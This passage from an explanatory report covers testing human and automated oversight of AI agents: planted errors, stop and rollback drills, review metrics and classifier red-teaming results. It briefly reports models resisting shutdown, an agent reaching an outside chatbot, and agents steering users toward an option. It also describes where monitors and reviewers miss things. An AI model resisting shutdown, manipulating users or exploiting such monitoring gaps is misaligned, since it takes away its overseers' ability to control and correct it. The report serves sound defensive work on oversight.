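The 200 minutes do not account for support tools or automated approvers, though the company would probably use both. If an automated approver wrongly blocked 0.4% of the 900 reversible actions, the rate in Anthropic's early test, it would wrongly block three or four an hour. If agents brought all of these to a person for two minutes each, that would add about seven minutes of work an hour.

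### Planting known errors

Seeded errors are the most direct test of whether reviewers catch bad requests. The company writes a bad request, such as a payment to a supplier whose bank account doesn't match the one on file, and places it among the real ones. The software must block this request even if a reviewer approves it. Afterwards, the reviewer learns which request was planted.

Reid and colleagues suggest testing reviewers with invented failures and replays of real near misses. The company knows the right answer to an invented case because it wrote the case. For a real one, people first have to judge it with plenty of time and resources. The company then gives the case to reviewers under a normal workload and counts how many catch the problem. The gap between the two results gives a rough idea of how much the workload reduces what reviewers catch.

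American regulators already require similar tests in other fields. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, point to airport security, where the authorities project images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray displays. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the testing body knows but the laboratory doesn't. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably make detection look better than it is, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

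Small tests are also imprecise. Suppose the company plants one error a day among the held actions and reviewers catch 15 of the first 20. The catch rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 91%, so the company can't tell whether its reviewers miss one error in ten or nearly half. If they catch 12 of the next 20, the drop may well be chance. If they caught 150 of 200, the interval would shrink to about 68% to 81%, but planting 200 errors at one a day takes 200 working days.

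The results are even less informative about individuals. If the four reviewers share the 20 errors equally, each sees five. Someone who catches all five could still have a true catch rate of about 48%, so managers shouldn't use such a score to rank or discipline people.

Small groups are a problem in research too. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) recruited eight machine-learning researchers to test whether an AI tool helps experts find errors in a research paper written by an agent. Four had only the paper and its code, and four also had the tool. In a group of four, one person who happens to know the subject well can shift the average a great deal.

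Where the company plants the errors matters as much as how many it plants. A catch rate of 75% among held actions doesn't measure how many errors get through among the 900 actions that run without approval. If the company planted 20 errors among those, a random 2% audit would most likely include none of them. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose an end-to-end measure, the share of flaws planted across all the agents' activity that get past both the automated monitors and the people. This requires the company to plant errors before the software sorts actions into tiers. Many of the planted actions will run, so they need harmless targets, such as dummy customer records.

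Ghanem wants companies to keep their test cases secret and replace them regularly, because an attacker who knows them can design an attack that looks different from them. He also suggests measuring how many errors reviewers catch without AI, to check whether they still have the skill. Comparing catch rates in busy and quiet hours would show how much volume matters. It would also give some evidence on his untested hypothesis that, when there are many actions, auditing a sample works better than approving every one.

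The people who approve large decisions need testing too. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents were secretly told to favour one option, and the people using them chose that option 86% of the time. Some of them might have chosen it anyway, so the figure doesn't show how much the agents influenced them. A company could occasionally send an owner an envelope for renewal with one limit set far too high, and see whether the owner signs it.

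### Drills for stopping and undoing

In a stop drill, a test agent starts doing something that looks harmful, such as deleting 12,000 dummy records. The manager on duty doesn't know when the drill will happen. A colleague records when the deletions start, when the alarm sounds, when the manager presses stop and when the last deletion takes place. Ghanem compares the total time with how long the harm would take to occur. Ghanem also wants the company to keep a log of its drills.

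These separate times show which step to improve. Pistillo and colleagues quote OpenAI's account of an incident in which an agent reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but nobody ended the run for another two and a half hours. Nearly nine-tenths of the time passed after the review began, and an instant alarm would have saved at most 15 minutes.

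The drill should use controls that work regardless of what the model does. Perez explains that the program around a model is ordinary software, so people can halt it by cancelling a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection. Instructing the model to stop is less reliable because it may not comply. Perez cites an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which most models became more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task.

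The test agent should also start a second agent and schedule a job for later, and the drill succeeds only if the stop reaches both. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the shutdown signal on to every agent the stopped one has started, and giving each a time limit in case the signal fails. They say reviewers also need other powers, including pausing a workflow, withdrawing access to one tool and switching to manual work. A manager who has practised only the full stop may hesitate to use it when a smaller step would be enough.

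A surge drill tests the rule about excess load. The company sends reviewers 40 held requests in an hour instead of 20, using dummy requests for the extra 20. If the rule works, the software slows the agents and reviews still take about five minutes. If the agents continue at full speed and the reviews get shorter, the rule is not being enforced.

A surge in a real incident could be far larger. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of 5,000 alerts arriving at a team that normally reads about 50 a week. At that rate, the team would need almost two years to clear them. It could work faster in an emergency, but probably not the hundred times faster needed to finish in a week.

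The company also needs to rehearse rollback, because the 900 actions run without approval on the assumption that someone can undo them. Each working day, it can perform one of the 36 kinds of action in a copy of the live system, then let other work in the copy continue for as long as an auditor would normally take to notice a mistake. Someone then reverses the action, checks whether everything was restored and whether the newer work survived, and records how long the repair took. Testing all 36 kinds takes just over seven weeks.

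If a rehearsal fails for one kind of action, the company would have to stop agents from taking that kind of action until the repair works. Holding those actions for individual review instead would add too much work. If all 36 kinds are equally common, each accounts for 25 actions an hour, which would add 125 minutes of review every hour.

Reid and colleagues also recommend deliberately breaking parts of the system to see whether the rest contains the fault, recovers from it or makes it worse. Testers can make a tool respond late, give contradictory results or fail entirely. If they had made the shop's stock system report an empty warehouse, they would have found that Ruiz's envelope let the agent keep ordering boxes.

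### What to watch between tests

Seeded errors and drills give only a few results a month, so in between the company can watch figures its software already records. Reid and colleagues list the age of the queue, approvals per hour, the time spent on each review, and the rates of escalations (decisions sent to someone more senior), overrides (decisions that go against the agent's proposal) and seeded errors caught. Most of these figures have more than one possible interpretation.

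| Measure | What may be wrong | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The oldest request gets older | Too few reviewers, or too many agents | One hard case that someone is rightly taking time over |
| Time per review falls | Reviewers have stopped reading | A better screen, or easier requests |
| Overrides fall | Reviewers accept whatever they see | The agent has improved |
| Escalations fall to zero | Staff don't know whom to ask, or fear looking slow | Clearer rules have settled the doubtful cases |

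Review time and the number of seeded errors caught are more informative together than separately. If reviews get shorter and reviewers still catch as many seeded errors as before, the new screen probably works. If reviews get shorter and reviewers catch fewer, they are probably rushing.

Ghanem compares the median review time with the decision window, but if the median is four minutes and the window is five, nearly half of the reviews could finish too late. It is safer to measure the share of decisions that arrive in time, with the wait included. Ghanem also suggests checking decision records for missing information, such as the evidence the reviewer saw or the limit that applied.

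Another of his measures works only if reviewers record their own judgment before they see the agent's recommendation. The company can then see how often the recommendation changes their minds. Suppose reviewers at first want to refuse 8 of 100 held actions but approve 7 of those 8 after reading the agent's reasons. The reasons may be good, or the reviewers may give way too easily. Seeded errors that come with persuasive but false reasons would help the company tell which.

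Individual decisions don't show whether anyone understands a long task that several agents carried out together. To test this, Reid and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a finished job and asking them to reconstruct what happened, why, on what evidence, and where a person could have stepped in. The company records how accurate they are, how long they take, how confident they feel and which transfers between agents they miss. A team that can't explain a finished job from its full record is unlikely to follow one in progress.

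The approval rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret, because it depends on both the agents and the reviewers. Suppose two companies each review 1,000 requests from their agents. At the first, 40 requests are wrong, and careful reviewers refuse 30 of those and nothing else. At the second, only five are wrong, and the reviewers refuse 30 requests at random without reading any. Both companies approve 97%, although only the first has careful reviewers. The second even lets fewer bad requests through, about five compared with ten, because its agents make fewer mistakes.

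Claude Code users also approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic infers that many users click by reflex. That may well be right, but Anthropic's test with planted commands is much better evidence for it than the approval rate is.

### Who has published results

Few organisations have published tests of this kind for AI agents, and those tests mostly cover software. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where Pistillo and colleagues work, inserted artificial attacks into real records of coding agents' work to test Anthropic's auto mode. According to Anthropic, Apollo shared some of the successful attacks and withheld others for a second test. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate over both sets fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those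 the old version had caught. A company would not notice these new failures if it retested only the attacks that the old version had missed.

Anthropic used planted commands to test people who approve an agent's actions while they work. AI companies also employ reviewers who read what automated monitors flag. Pistillo and colleagues report that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of those reviewers. They quote Anthropic acknowledging that it had not extensively evaluated its human review or the automated summaries that come before it. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

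Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week. Software filters and summarises them, and people read about 50. If those 50 were picked at random, a planted error that the monitors had flagged would reach a person about one time in 2,000. The filter is meant to do far better than chance, and testing it requires planting the error before the filter rather than giving it directly to the people who read the 50.
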